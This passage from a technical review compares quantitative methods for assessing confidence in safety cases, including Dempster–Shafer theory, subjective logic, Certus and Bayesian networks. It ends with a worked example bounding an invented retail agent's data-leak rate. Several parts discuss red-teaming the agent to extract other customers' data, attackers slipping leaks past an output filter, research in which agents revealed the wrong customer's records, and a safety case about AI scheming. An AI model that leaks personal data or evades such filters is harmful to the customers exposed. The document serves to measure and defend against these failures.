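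*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tested model panels more directly by comparing simulated experts with nine human experts on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often lower estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they expressed less uncertainty. Agreement between the two groups doesn't prove that either is right, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

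In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested panels on a quantity they could check, an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark. The panels saw how other agents had done before making their estimates. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. The estimates were also well calibrated. Among estimates of similar size, the average estimate differed from the average true rate by only 1.6 to 4.1 points overall, depending on the model and benchmark. The ranges that panellists considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, so a safety team shouldn't treat them as confidence intervals. The estimates became little better than noise when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, which suggests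 that a panel might do worse on a new agent it knows nothing about.

Benchmark scores are only a stand-in for the figures a safety case needs. People usually can't observe in time whether an argument's assumptions hold, so they can't score the estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants still saw promise in simulated experts, partly because few people know both AI development and the relevant area of risk. The report recommends that simulated experts follow the same structured process as human panels.

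Even when figures are easy to get, few teams have used confidence calculations. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites earlier findings that the extra effort discourages practitioners. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Two of them weighed the evidence numerically. They valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but found that its outputs "were not directly useful".

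Barrett and Bloomfield then worked together on the trial safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Its main claim has a limit of one in 10,000, but they judged the case too immature for confidence figures and listed the missing confidence assessment as an open defeater.

### Whether the figures fit the rules

The product-of-doubts rule needs the share of concerns that each line of evidence eliminates. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors how probable the claim is given the evidence, and the answer also reflects how confident the assessors were beforehand. Multiplying the doubts from two such answers counts that earlier confidence twice.

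Probability theory offers a check. If the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, the combined odds are:

combined odds = (odds after result 1 × odds after result 2) / odds before either

Confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. The rule's answer for this pair was 99.5%.

| Confidence before either result | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% |
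| 80% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 95% |

The rule is nearly right for an assessor who began at 50%. For one who began at 90% and was still at 90% after static analysis, that analysis added nothing, so the combined figure should stay at the 95% that testing produced. Bloomfield and Rushby tell assessors to check separately how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one, but they don't include the result in the confidence figure they use for higher-level claims. Assessors should therefore record their confidence both before and after seeing the evidence.

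The partition rule can mislead in a similar way. Most assessors who are asked about a hazard will estimate how likely it is to be under control. If the main claim requires every hazard to be under control, its probability can't exceed that of the least certain part, which was 80% in the earlier example. If the three parts are independent, the main claim's probability is 68.4%, compared with the 90.5% from the weighted sum. A weighted sum of such probabilities is correct when exactly one part will apply, for example if the agent will run on one of three networks and each weight is the chance that it will run on that network.

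Planting known faults would give the company a more direct estimate of the share of concerns eliminated, but only for the kinds of fault its engineers can think of. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the whole set of concerns as a space of possibilities rather than a population that can be sampled, so the company still has to judge what share of the unknown concerns it has eliminated.

### Comparisons that survive rough figures

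Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the rules mainly to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more work is worthwhile. An analyst can do this by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. The inputs can be inexact as long as the rule is the right one.

Suppose the company can raise only one of the three figures in the common example, and only by five points. If the figures are for independent sub-claims that must all hold, the company gains most by improving the weakest. Raising 80% to 85% takes the product from 61.2% to 65.0%, while raising 90% to 95% takes it to 64.6%. If the figures are for independent lines of evidence for the same claim, the company gains most by improving the strongest. Raising 90% to 95% halves the remaining doubt, while raising 80% to 85% cuts it by only a quarter.

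Some conclusions hold over a wide range of figures. A claim that depends entirely on a side-claim with 90% confidence can't reach 95%, however many tests the company adds for other parts of the argument. If a decision would be the same at both Fréchet bounds, nobody needs to work out how the evidence overlaps.

The company can also use rough figures to find out how much confidence it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk when the argument may be wrong:

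overall risk = *P* × risk if the argument is right + (1 − *P*) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose *P*, the confidence in the argument, is 95%, and the agent damages one job in 10,000 if the argument is right and one in 100 if it is wrong. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about six in 10,000, and most of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Raising confidence to 99% would cut the rate to about two in 10,000. Keeping confidence at 95% but restricting the agent's permissions, so that it would damage only one job in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, would cut the rate to about 1.5 in 10,000. On these figures, the restriction would help the company more than a great deal of further testing.

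## Other ways to calculate confidence, and the case against them

An assessor who gives a claim 50% confidence may have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. The probability rules in Assurance 2.0 don't distinguish these situations. Other methods do, and some also handle contradictory evidence or show how one result depends on another. Critics have shown that many of these methods can give absurd answers.

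### Dempster–Shafer theory

Arthur Dempster developed the basic idea of Dempster-Shafer theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. An assessor divides a belief mass of 1 among the possible answers and sets of answers. For a claim that is either true or false, the mass is split among "true", "false" and "either". Mass on "either" is uncommitted, because the assessor has no evidence for assigning it to one side. Strong evidence on both sides might give masses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while no evidence at all gives 0, 0 and 1.

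Belief in the claim is the mass assigned to "true", and plausibility is that mass plus the uncommitted mass. Belief is the lower limit on the claim's probability, and plausibility is the upper limit.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources:

1. Multiply each mass from one source by each mass from the other.
2. Assign each product to whatever the two sets of answers have in common. "True" and "either" have "true" in common. "True" and "false" have nothing in common, so their product counts as conflict.
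3. Discard the conflict, *K*, and divide the remaining masses by 1 − *K* so that they add up to 1 again. This last step is normalisation.

As a formula, the combined mass on a set *C* is:

*m*(*C*) = Σ<sub>*A*∩*B*=*C*</sub> *m*<sub>1</sub>(*A*)*m*<sub>2</sub>(*B*) / (1 − *K*)

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) works through an example with the claim that a hazard has a probability below one in a million. The evidence comes from a set of tests and a fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of faults that could cause the hazard.

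| Evidence | True | False | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tests | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

The conflict is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.19. The products for "true" add up to 0.66, and dividing by 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 gives 0.815.

### Zadeh's example

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh published a case in which Dempster's rule seems to fail. One doctor gives a mass of 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis. Another, equally reliable, gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. They agree only on meningitis, which gets a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides what is left by its total, 0.0001, so meningitis ends up with a mass of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

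Defenders of the rule reply that this result follows from the inputs. The first doctor left no mass for concussion and the second left none for a tumour, so if both are right, only meningitis remains. They see the mistake as assigning zero to a diagnosis that a fallible doctor can't rule out. An assessor can correct this by discounting each source, which means moving some of its mass to "any of the three" to allow for error.

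Others changed the rule for combining evidence. Ronald Yager's version treats conflict as belief not committed to any particular answer. Philippe Smets's transferable belief model skips normalisation and keeps the conflict as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the list. Another option is to average the two doctors' beliefs, which keeps both views in the result.

| Method | Tumour | Concussion | Meningitis | Remaining mass |
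|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 100% | None |
| Dempster's rule after 10% discounting | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% uncommitted |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% uncommitted |
| Smets's model | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% on "none of these" |
| Average | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | None |

Bloomfield and Rushby take the large number of alternative rules as a sign that the details are unsettled. When *K* is close to 1, a simpler option is for a safety team to stop and find out why the sources disagree.

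### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, uses the same three masses under the names belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*). It adds a base rate (*a*), the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. The four values form an opinion, whose expected probability is *b* + *au*. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have an expected probability of 50%, but anyone who reads the full opinion can tell them apart.

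Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply this to a whole safety argument in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They give each claim, assumption and piece of evidence an opinion. They give each link two opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false.

In their worked example, one piece of evidence has the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If it is sound, the opinion about the claim above it is (0.95, 0, 0.05), and if it is unsound, the claim is certainly false. The calculation is:

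- Belief: 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76
- Disbelief: 0.1 × 1 = 0.10
- Uncertainty: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14

A second claim, about an alternative safeguard, has a belief of 0.57. Either safeguard would be enough, so belief that at least one works is 1 − 0.24 × 0.43, or about 0.90. The next link reduces that to 0.85. At the top of the argument, the opinion is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). Even if every piece of evidence were certain, belief at the top would be only 0.86, because every link adds some uncertainty.

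An opinion can also come from counts. With *r* favourable observations, *s* unfavourable ones and a prior weight of 2, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). The company's 500 clean trials would give a belief of 0.996 that the next trial will be clean. But the company claims that damage occurs in at most one job in 10,000, and with the usual base rate of 0.5, the same counts give that claim a probability of only about 5%. Entering 0.996 as confidence in the claim would be a serious mistake that the software could not detect.

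Subjective logic has separate operations for combining independent and dependent evidence, so the assessor has to know which applies. If the company entered the same 500 trials twice as independent evidence, uncertainty would fall from 0.4% to 0.2% without any new information. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence in real arguments is often not independent, for example when several metrics are calculated from the same dataset.

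### Certus

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) presents a small programming language for assessors who are comfortable calling their confidence "high" but not 0.74. Each level of confidence is a fuzzy set, a range with blurred edges. Values from 0.6 to 0.8 count fully as "high", while those from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9 count partly.

Assessors also write the rule for each step of the argument. In an example about a car's adaptive cruise control, one rule caps confidence at "high" when the only support is an inspection of the source code, however good the inspection. Another bases confidence in a claim on its main branch if the second branch has at least "high" confidence, and otherwise on the lower of the two. The company could write a rule that any unexplained file damage reduces confidence to "very low", whatever the other test results.

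This freedom makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the quality of the result depends on the rules. Certus has a built-in rule called FUSE that scores the levels from 0 ("zero") to 6 ("certain"), averages them and rounds down. If 20 hazards have "very high" confidence and one has "zero", the average is 4.76 and the overall level is "high". Taking the minimum would give "zero", which is the right answer if the claim is that every hazard is under control.

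Diemert and Weber compared Certus with a Bayesian calculation on the same cruise control argument. The calculation gave 0.39, which they considered consistent with the Certus result, though perhaps slightly low. Agreement on one example doesn't show that either method is accurate, and they say studies still have to establish whether Certus gives trustworthy results.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow points from one node to another whose probability depends on it. A node without incoming arrows has a probability for each of its possible values. Every other node has a table that lists these probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Software can calculate how learning the value of one node changes the probabilities of the others.

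The company could use a network for its agent trials and monitor test, which share a definition of a forbidden command. Suppose the agent is unsafe. One node represents whether the definition is right, and arrows run from it to the results of the two tests.

| | Definition right (90%) | Definition wrong (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agent passes the first test | 10% | 90% |
| Unsafe agent passes the second test | 10% | 90% |

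An unsafe agent passes each test 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of the time. If the tests were independent, it would pass both 3.2% of the time. With the shared definition, it passes both 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 9% of the time.

Suppose an acceptable agent always passes, and an assessor starts with 50% confidence that this agent is acceptable. Two passes raise that to 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 92%. Treating the tests as independent would give 97%. The company can also use the network to decide what to do next. Passing a third test with the same definition would raise confidence only to 93%, while finding out for certain that the definition is right would raise it to 99%.

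Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these networks for steps with complicated dependencies, and they build a larger one about software testing. It gives a 99.5% probability that a program that passes its tests is correct. Their inputs imply that the probability was already 98.5% before testing. An incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, so the tests are weak evidence. Requiring a specification that is easy to test cuts that pass rate to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby say their input probabilities were "plucked from the air", and that the relationships the network reveals can matter more than the values.

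Filling in the tables is the main burden. A yes-or-no node with *k* yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 2<sup>*k*</sup> probabilities, which is 1,024 when *k* is 10. A shortcut called noisy-OR needs only one number for each incoming arrow. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use it for a claim with two independent supports:

confidence = 1 − (1 − *pg*<sub>*B*</sub>)(1 − *qg*<sub>*C*</sub>)

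Here *g*<sub>*B*</sub> and *g*<sub>*C*</sub> are the confidence in each support, and *p* and *q* are the confidence in each inference from a support to the claim. If both inferences are certain and confidence in the supports is 50% and 75%, confidence in the claim is 87.5%. The shortcut saves work by assuming that the supports act separately, so a team that uses it for two tests with a shared definition loses the main advantage of the network.

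### Comparing the methods

| Method | Ignorance | Conflict | Dependence | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability rules of Assurance 2.0 | Part of ordinary doubt | Reviewers resolve it first | A suitable rule, or bounds | Confidence in each lowest-level claim and side-claim, plus weights for some steps |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Uncommitted mass | Depends on the combination rule | Dempster's rule assumes there is none | Masses for each piece of evidence, and a rule for each step |
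| Subjective logic | Uncertainty | Belief and disbelief can both be high | Separate operations for independent and dependent evidence | An opinion for each piece of evidence, and two for each link |
| Certus | A vague level of confidence | The assessor's rules, including rules for defeaters | Only if the assessor writes it into the rules | A level for each piece of evidence, and a rule for each step |
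| Bayesian network | Starting probabilities, with no separate measure | Updates the probabilities | Arrows and tables | A starting probability or a table for every node |

Diemert and Weber estimated that an argument with about 350 nodes would take 13 hours to assess with Certus, 14 with a simplified Bayesian method and 26 with a Dempster–Shafer method. They assumed that software supplies sensible defaults for most steps, that each decision about a piece of evidence takes five minutes and that each decision about a step takes 30 seconds. They didn't time real users, and the Bayesian figure doesn't include the time needed to build a network that represents dependence properly.

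If two important results share an assumption, building a small Bayesian network for that part of the argument seems the best use of effort. Uncommitted mass is useful when a decision-maker needs to know how much of the doubt comes from missing evidence. Neither justifies recalculating confidence across a whole safety case.

### Counterexamples from NASA

Graydon and Holloway, researchers at NASA, examined twelve published techniques for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each technique's own example and then changed it to see whether the answer remained plausible.

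Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. That doesn't mean the other three are sound. They couldn't reproduce a worked example for two of them, and the third's example was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

The most common fault they found, in six techniques, was that good evidence on one point could hide missing or contrary evidence on another. In one of their counterexamples, the top claim is that all 21 hazards are under control.

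1. Formal proofs support the first 20 hazard claims, each with a belief of 0.8. The last claim rests on the fault tree analysis and tests from the earlier table, which give 0.815.
2. The technique averages the beliefs: (20 × 0.8 + 0.815)/21 = 0.801.
3. Operating records then show that the last hazard is occurring far more often than the limit allows. The assessor gives these records masses of 0.05 for "true", 0.90 for "false" and 0.05 uncommitted.
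4. Dempster's rule cuts belief that this hazard is under control to 0.326 and raises disbelief to 0.660.
5. The new average is (20 × 0.8 + 0.326)/21 = 0.777.

Belief that *every* hazard is under control therefore falls by only 0.024 when one hazard is known to be happening. The calculation also makes the assessor look better informed about that hazard, whose uncommitted mass falls from 0.074 to 0.014 because normalisation discards a conflict of 0.74.

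The second fault, found in three techniques, was that the result depended on how analysts divided the hazards. Suppose the operating records don't exist, but one of the 20 proofs turns out to be worthless and belief in it falls to 0.05. The average belief is then 0.765. If analysts describe the other 19 proved hazards as one broad hazard, the average falls to 0.555, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed. Graydon and Holloway give 0.079 for the second case and conclude that the argument goes from acceptable to unacceptable. They appear to have divided by 21 instead of 3. With the correct figure, the argument would probably still pass the technique's loose test, which compares belief with uncertainty, but a drop of 0.21 caused by relabelling is still a fault.

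Other techniques had different problems. One that multiplies confidence values gave "very low" confidence in a system even though the assessor had at least "high" confidence in the control of all 20 hazards. In another, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any technique worked. One team had compared its calculations with the judgements of 31 students, but had used the same data to set up the method. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway called for three kinds of research:

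- Do different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar answers?
- Do different but acceptable arguments about the same system get similar answers?
- Do systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents?

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 that their method avoids these counterexamples. Reviewers have to resolve defeaters before anyone calculates confidence, so they would reject the claim about the 21st hazard as soon as they saw the operating records, before any averaging. A nearly worthless hazard list would also stop the assessment. Even if someone continued, multiplying by 0.1% confidence in the list would reduce a confidence of 90% to 0.09%.

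This is a good answer to the extreme cases. It works less well when a weak claim is plausible enough for reviewers to accept. If 20 hazard claims have 95% confidence and one has 70%, their equal-weight average is still 93.8%. Reviewers would have to look at the separate figures to see the weak claim.

Their reply about dividing hazards is also incomplete. In their example, two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and splitting the first into ten raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true of tests, but a formal proof that covers ten situations is no weaker when someone lists them separately. Their weighted rule for separate hazards allows a better remedy, which is to give the ten parts the same total weight as the original sub-claim and so keep the result at 72.5%.

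The reply doesn't meet the demand for empirical validation. It gives reasons why Assurance 2.0 should give sensible results, but no evidence that separate teams would agree on a confidence figure or that higher figures correspond to safer systems. It also makes the method depend on reviewers' ability to recognise an unsound argument, which needs testing too. This lack of evidence matters for AI because *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* chose Assurance 2.0 partly for its promise to address Graydon and Holloway's concerns.

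### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative confidence method on a real system.

Thirteen people viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that the results were trustworthy, or that a few numbers could represent a detailed argument. Others didn't know how they would defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. The supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts gave more useful judgements when they had a starting figure to react to.

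The participants came from the researchers' professional contacts, and most of the critics had never used the methods on a real system. Their opinions help to explain why few people use quantitative methods, but they don't show that the methods are inaccurate. The interviews contain more direct evidence that looking for defeaters is useful. One participant's company had produced several safety cases for its product before it began looking for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems it had missed, about half of which were hard to fix.

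Apparently no one has yet published a test of whether calculated confidence predicts outcomes. AI developers could run a limited one more easily than the nuclear or aviation industry, because they can check many of their claims within weeks. For example, the company could calculate its confidence that the monitor will catch at least 80% of the commands an outside team plants next month, and compare that figure with the result. With about 100 separate claims at 90% confidence each, it would probably notice if only 80% turned out to be true. Good results would support using the method for similar claims, but would be much weaker evidence of its accuracy for rare disasters.

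## A worked example: five results and one claim about data leaks

An online retailer wants to claim that its customer-service agent leaks another customer's data in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations (0.1%). The retailer, the agent and all five results below are invented. A leak means a user sees personal data from somebody else's account, and an attack is a conversation in which the user tries to cause a leak.

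| Evidence | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The language model alone, without access to customer records | No leaks in 520 prompts |
| Attack tool | The agent with its records, but without its output filter | 24 of 200 goals reached within 50 attempts, each attempt a new conversation |
| Expert campaigns | The full system | No leak in five campaigns |
| Filter test | The output filter alone | 98% of synthetic leaks caught |
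| Pilot | The full system, with ordinary users | 3 confirmed leaks in 20,000 conversations |

### A test that nothing could fail

The benchmark has no weight in this argument because the model had no customer records to leak. A leaky model and a safe one would both have scored zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The same problem can be harder to spot when a test does include records. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates a shop's customer service. Its search tool returns the first customer whose name and zip code match, but no two customers in the benchmark share both, so it could never return the wrong person. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the search returned this second customer first, 13 agents revealed the second customer's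 data in 93% of conversations and changed the wrong account in 23%. When it returned the right customer first, neither happened.

Testers can guard against this by recording whether a leak was possible. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine tasks such as handling refunds, and marked a safety check "not applicable" if the agent never took the risky step. In one set of runs, 67 of a model's 350 checks were not applicable. The model passed 227 of the other 283, or 80%, and counting the 67 as passes would have raised that to 84%. Under this rule, the retailer's benchmark has 520 "not applicable" results and no passes.

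### Ordinary conversations and attacks

The pilot and the attack tool tested different kinds of conversation, so the retailer splits its claim in the same way. It assumes that 1% of conversations will be attacks:

overall leak rate = 0.99 × rate in ordinary conversations + 0.01 × rate in attacks

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses the same weighted average for nuclear protection systems, which have to respond to several kinds of emergency.

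Three leaks in 20,000 pilot conversations is a rate of 0.015%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.039%. If the true rate were 0.039%, a pilot of this size would find three or fewer leaks only 5% of the time. Ordinary conversations therefore contribute at most 0.99 × 0.039%, or about 0.038%, leaving about 0.062 percentage points for attacks.

The attack tool reached 12% of its goals, with up to 50 attempts at each, but the claim is stated per conversation. The average success rate per attempt could be as low as 0.26% (1 − 0.88<sup>1/50</sup>) if every goal is equally hard and attempts are independent, or as high as 12% if the tool always succeeds on 24 goals and never on the rest.

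A log of individual attempts would narrow this range. If it showed, for example, that the tool had reached only four goals on its first attempt, the first-attempt rate would be 2%, with an upper bound of 4.5%. The retailer kept only the totals, so it has to plan for 12%.

### Whether the filter stops the attacks

The attack tool ran without the filter, which catches 98% of synthetic leaks. If the filter also catches 98% of the leaks that attacks cause, 12% × 2% = 0.24% of attacks succeed against the full system. The overall bound is then 0.038% + 0.01 × 0.24%, or about 0.041%, and the claim holds comfortably. If every successful attack also gets past the filter, the overall bound is 0.038% + 0.01 × 12%, or about 0.16%, and the claim fails.

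So the claim depends on whether the filter's misses are independent of the attacks' successes. There is good reason to doubt this, because a request that gets the agent to reveal an address in an unusual form may also hide the address from the filter. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem without any attacker. When they partly masked the addresses that agents could see, the agents tried to identify the right customer by reading out what remained. The agents named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen. A filter that looks for full addresses might miss all of these leaks.

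Littlewood and Povyakalo deal with a similar problem in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, for systems with two protective channels. They ask an assessor how probable it is that the channels are "not worse than independence". If the retailer thought this 90% probable for its agent and filter, and assumed that the filter would otherwise stop nothing, it would expect 0.9 × 0.24% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 1.4%, of attacks to succeed. The overall rate would then be about 0.053%, within the limit. But the retailer would still have a 10% doubt about the claim, because if the filter stopped nothing, the overall rate could be 0.16%, above the limit.

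### Sampling error and missed leaks

These totals are still too optimistic, for two reasons. Reaching 24 of 200 goals is compatible with a true rate as high as 16.5%. The pilot counted only confirmed leaks, so its result depends on the people who reviewed the logs.

Suppose the retailer plants some leaks in the logs and its reviewers find half of them. If the reviewers never raise a false alarm, the Rogan–Gladen correction simplifies to dividing the confirmed rate by the share of leaks they find. This doubles the pilot's upper bound to 0.078%.

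| Assumptions | Total if the filter catches 98% of attack leaks | Total if it catches none | Share it must catch for the claim to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of attacks succeed without the filter; reviewers find every leak | 0.041% | 0.158% | 49% |
| 16.5% succeed; reviewers find every leak | 0.042% | 0.203% | 63% |
| 16.5% succeed; reviewers find half | 0.080% | 0.241% | 86% |

The last column makes the dispute about independence easier to settle. Even in the last row, the retailer only has to show that the filter catches 86% of attack leaks, not 98%. A simple first check is to run the attack tool's 24 successful outputs through the filter. If the filter stops all 24, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 11.7%, below the 14% the claim allows. But the tool never had to get around a filter, and a real attacker who noticed one might ask for the data in code.

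If reviewers find less than about 39% of leaks, the bound for ordinary conversations alone is above 0.1%, and no evidence about attacks is enough to support the claim. Finding 20 of 40 planted leaks would not rule out a detection rate that low, since the true rate could be as low as 36%. Finding 100 of 200 would rule it out, since the true rate could then be no lower than about 44%.

Bishop and Povyakalo's nuclear example avoids most of this difficulty. The reactor should shut down in every simulated emergency, so a failure is easy to recognise. A leaked address can look like any other address, so a reviewer has to know whose it is to recognise the leak.

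### How many attacks to test

The retailer can also avoid the question of independence by testing attacks on the full system. The highest attack success rate that the claim can tolerate, or break-even rate, is:

(0.1% − 0.99 × 0.0388%) / 0.01 = about 6.2%

This assumes that reviewers found every leak in the pilot.

The five expert campaigns did use the full system, but there were far too few of them. With no leaks found in five campaigns, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign finds one is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/5</sup>, or 45%. By Kaur's rule, each campaign is one trial, because the experts adapted their attacks as they went. Even if each campaign included 40 conversations, the retailer could not count 200 clean trials and report a bound of 1.5%. The campaigns are still useful, since a leak in any of them would have shown the retailer a way past its filter.

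A test of 48 independent attack conversations with no leaks would be enough, giving an upper bound of 6.05% and bringing the overall bound to 0.099%. With 47, the overall bound would be 0.1001%, just over the limit. The attacks must represent real ones in both goals and methods, and 48 rewordings of one trick would not count as 48 independent trials.

If reviewers found only half of the pilot's leaks, the break-even rate drops to 2.3% and the retailer needs 128 clean attack conversations, assuming the testers notice every leak. If the testers also miss half of the leaks, the retailer needs 257. To make leaks easier to notice, the testers can give the test system invented customers whose details appear nowhere else, then search the agent's answers for those details.

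A good system can fail such a test by chance. If 0.24% of attacks succeed, the agent has only about a 74% chance of getting through 128 conversations without a leak. The retailer should therefore decide before the test what it will do if there is one leak.

The retailer could also improve the agent. If all three pilot leaks involved customers with the same name, the retailer could change the search tool. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that withheld every account until the user gave a matching street. When users were truthful and knew their street, it prevented these leaks by design, and agents completed about as many tasks as when no other customer had the user's name. An attacker who knows the victim's street could still get access to the victim's account.

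The retailer couldn't delete the three leaks from its results after making the change, because the new search tool might cause other problems. Bishop and Povyakalo note that engineers who find a failure in nuclear protection software have to correct it and restart testing from scratch. But a new pilot could be worthwhile. If reviewers checked another 20,000 conversations and found no leaks, then assuming they catch half of all leaks, the bound for ordinary conversations would be 0.030%, and the retailer would need 42 clean attack conversations instead of 128.

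### Combining the confidence levels

The overall bound combines a 95% bound for ordinary conversations with a 95% bound for attacks. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the total is at least 90%, regardless of how the two tests are related. To report at least 95%, the retailer could use two 97.5% bounds, but it would then need 278 clean attack conversations instead of 128. The increase is large because the pilot's bound also rises, taking up most of the 0.1% limit.

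These confidence levels treat the other assumptions as true. One of those is that reviewers find half of all leaks. If the retailer instead used a 95% lower bound from the planted leaks, it would be combining three bounds, and confidence would be at least 85%.

Ninety per cent confidence also doesn't limit how bad the agent could be if the claim is false. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out the worst case. If an assessor gives a probability of 1 − *x* that a failure rate is below *y*, the expected failure rate can be as high as *x* + *y* − *xy*. With 10% doubt and a limit of 0.1%, that maximum is about 10%. The expected rate would be that high only if the agent leaked in every conversation whenever the claim was false, which the pilot rules out. The retailer can use the pilot to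 argue for a much lower figure, but the 90% alone doesn't justify one.

### What the retailer can claim

On the present evidence, the retailer can make a claim about ordinary users only:

> The pilot version of the agent, with its filter on, leaks another customer's data in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with ordinary users like those in the pilot. We are 95% confident of this, provided that reviewers find at least half of all leaks.

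After 128 clean attack conversations on the same version, it could make the broader claim it wanted:

> With its filter on, this version of the agent leaks another customer's data in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. We can be at least 90% confident of this if reviewers find at least half of all leaks, attacks make up no more than 1% of conversations, and real attacks succeed no more often than those in the test.

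The retailer should attach the assumptions to the claim in its evidence graph, along with what would happen if each were wrong.

| Assumption | How to check it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find at least half of all leaks | Plant more leaks of different kinds | At 36%, the bound for ordinary users alone is 0.107% |
| Attacks are at most 1% of conversations | Estimate the share from live conversations | At 2%, the overall bound is 0.122% |
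| Real attacks succeed no more often than test attacks | Compare the test with attacks seen in use | The bound on attacks doesn't apply |
| The pilot searched the full customer database | Inspect the pilot's settings | More customers will have a namesake than in the pilot, so leaks may be more common |
| The agent and its filter haven't changed | Compare version records | The retailer has to repeat the affected tests |

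The 1% share of attacks is the weakest of these assumptions, because the retailer chose it without any data. An example from Bishop and Povyakalo shows how much a wrong share can matter. A system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which gives a bound of about 0.1%. Only six of the tests cover one rare kind of emergency. If that kind turns out to make up 10.2% of real emergencies instead of the assumed 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind would have kept it to 0.22%. Similarly, if the retailer had 248 clean attack conversations instead of 128, its claim would hold for any share of attacks up to 2%.

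### What an average would have shown

Suppose the retailer had turned each result into a success rate and averaged them. The benchmark and the expert campaigns would score 100%, the attack tool 88%, the filter 98% and the pilot 99.985%, for an average of 97.2%.

The 97.2% average doesn't measure the share of conversations without a leak. If it did, the leak rate would be 2.8%, or 28 times the limit. Useless evidence also raises the average. The benchmark couldn't detect a leak, but leaving it out lowers the average to 96.5%, and adding five more like it raises the average to 98.6%.

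The average is 97.2% whether the filter stops nearly every attack or none, and whether attacks make up 1% of conversations or 20%, even though the claim depends on both facts. Someone who saw only the average would have no reason to run the attack conversations still needed to test the claim.
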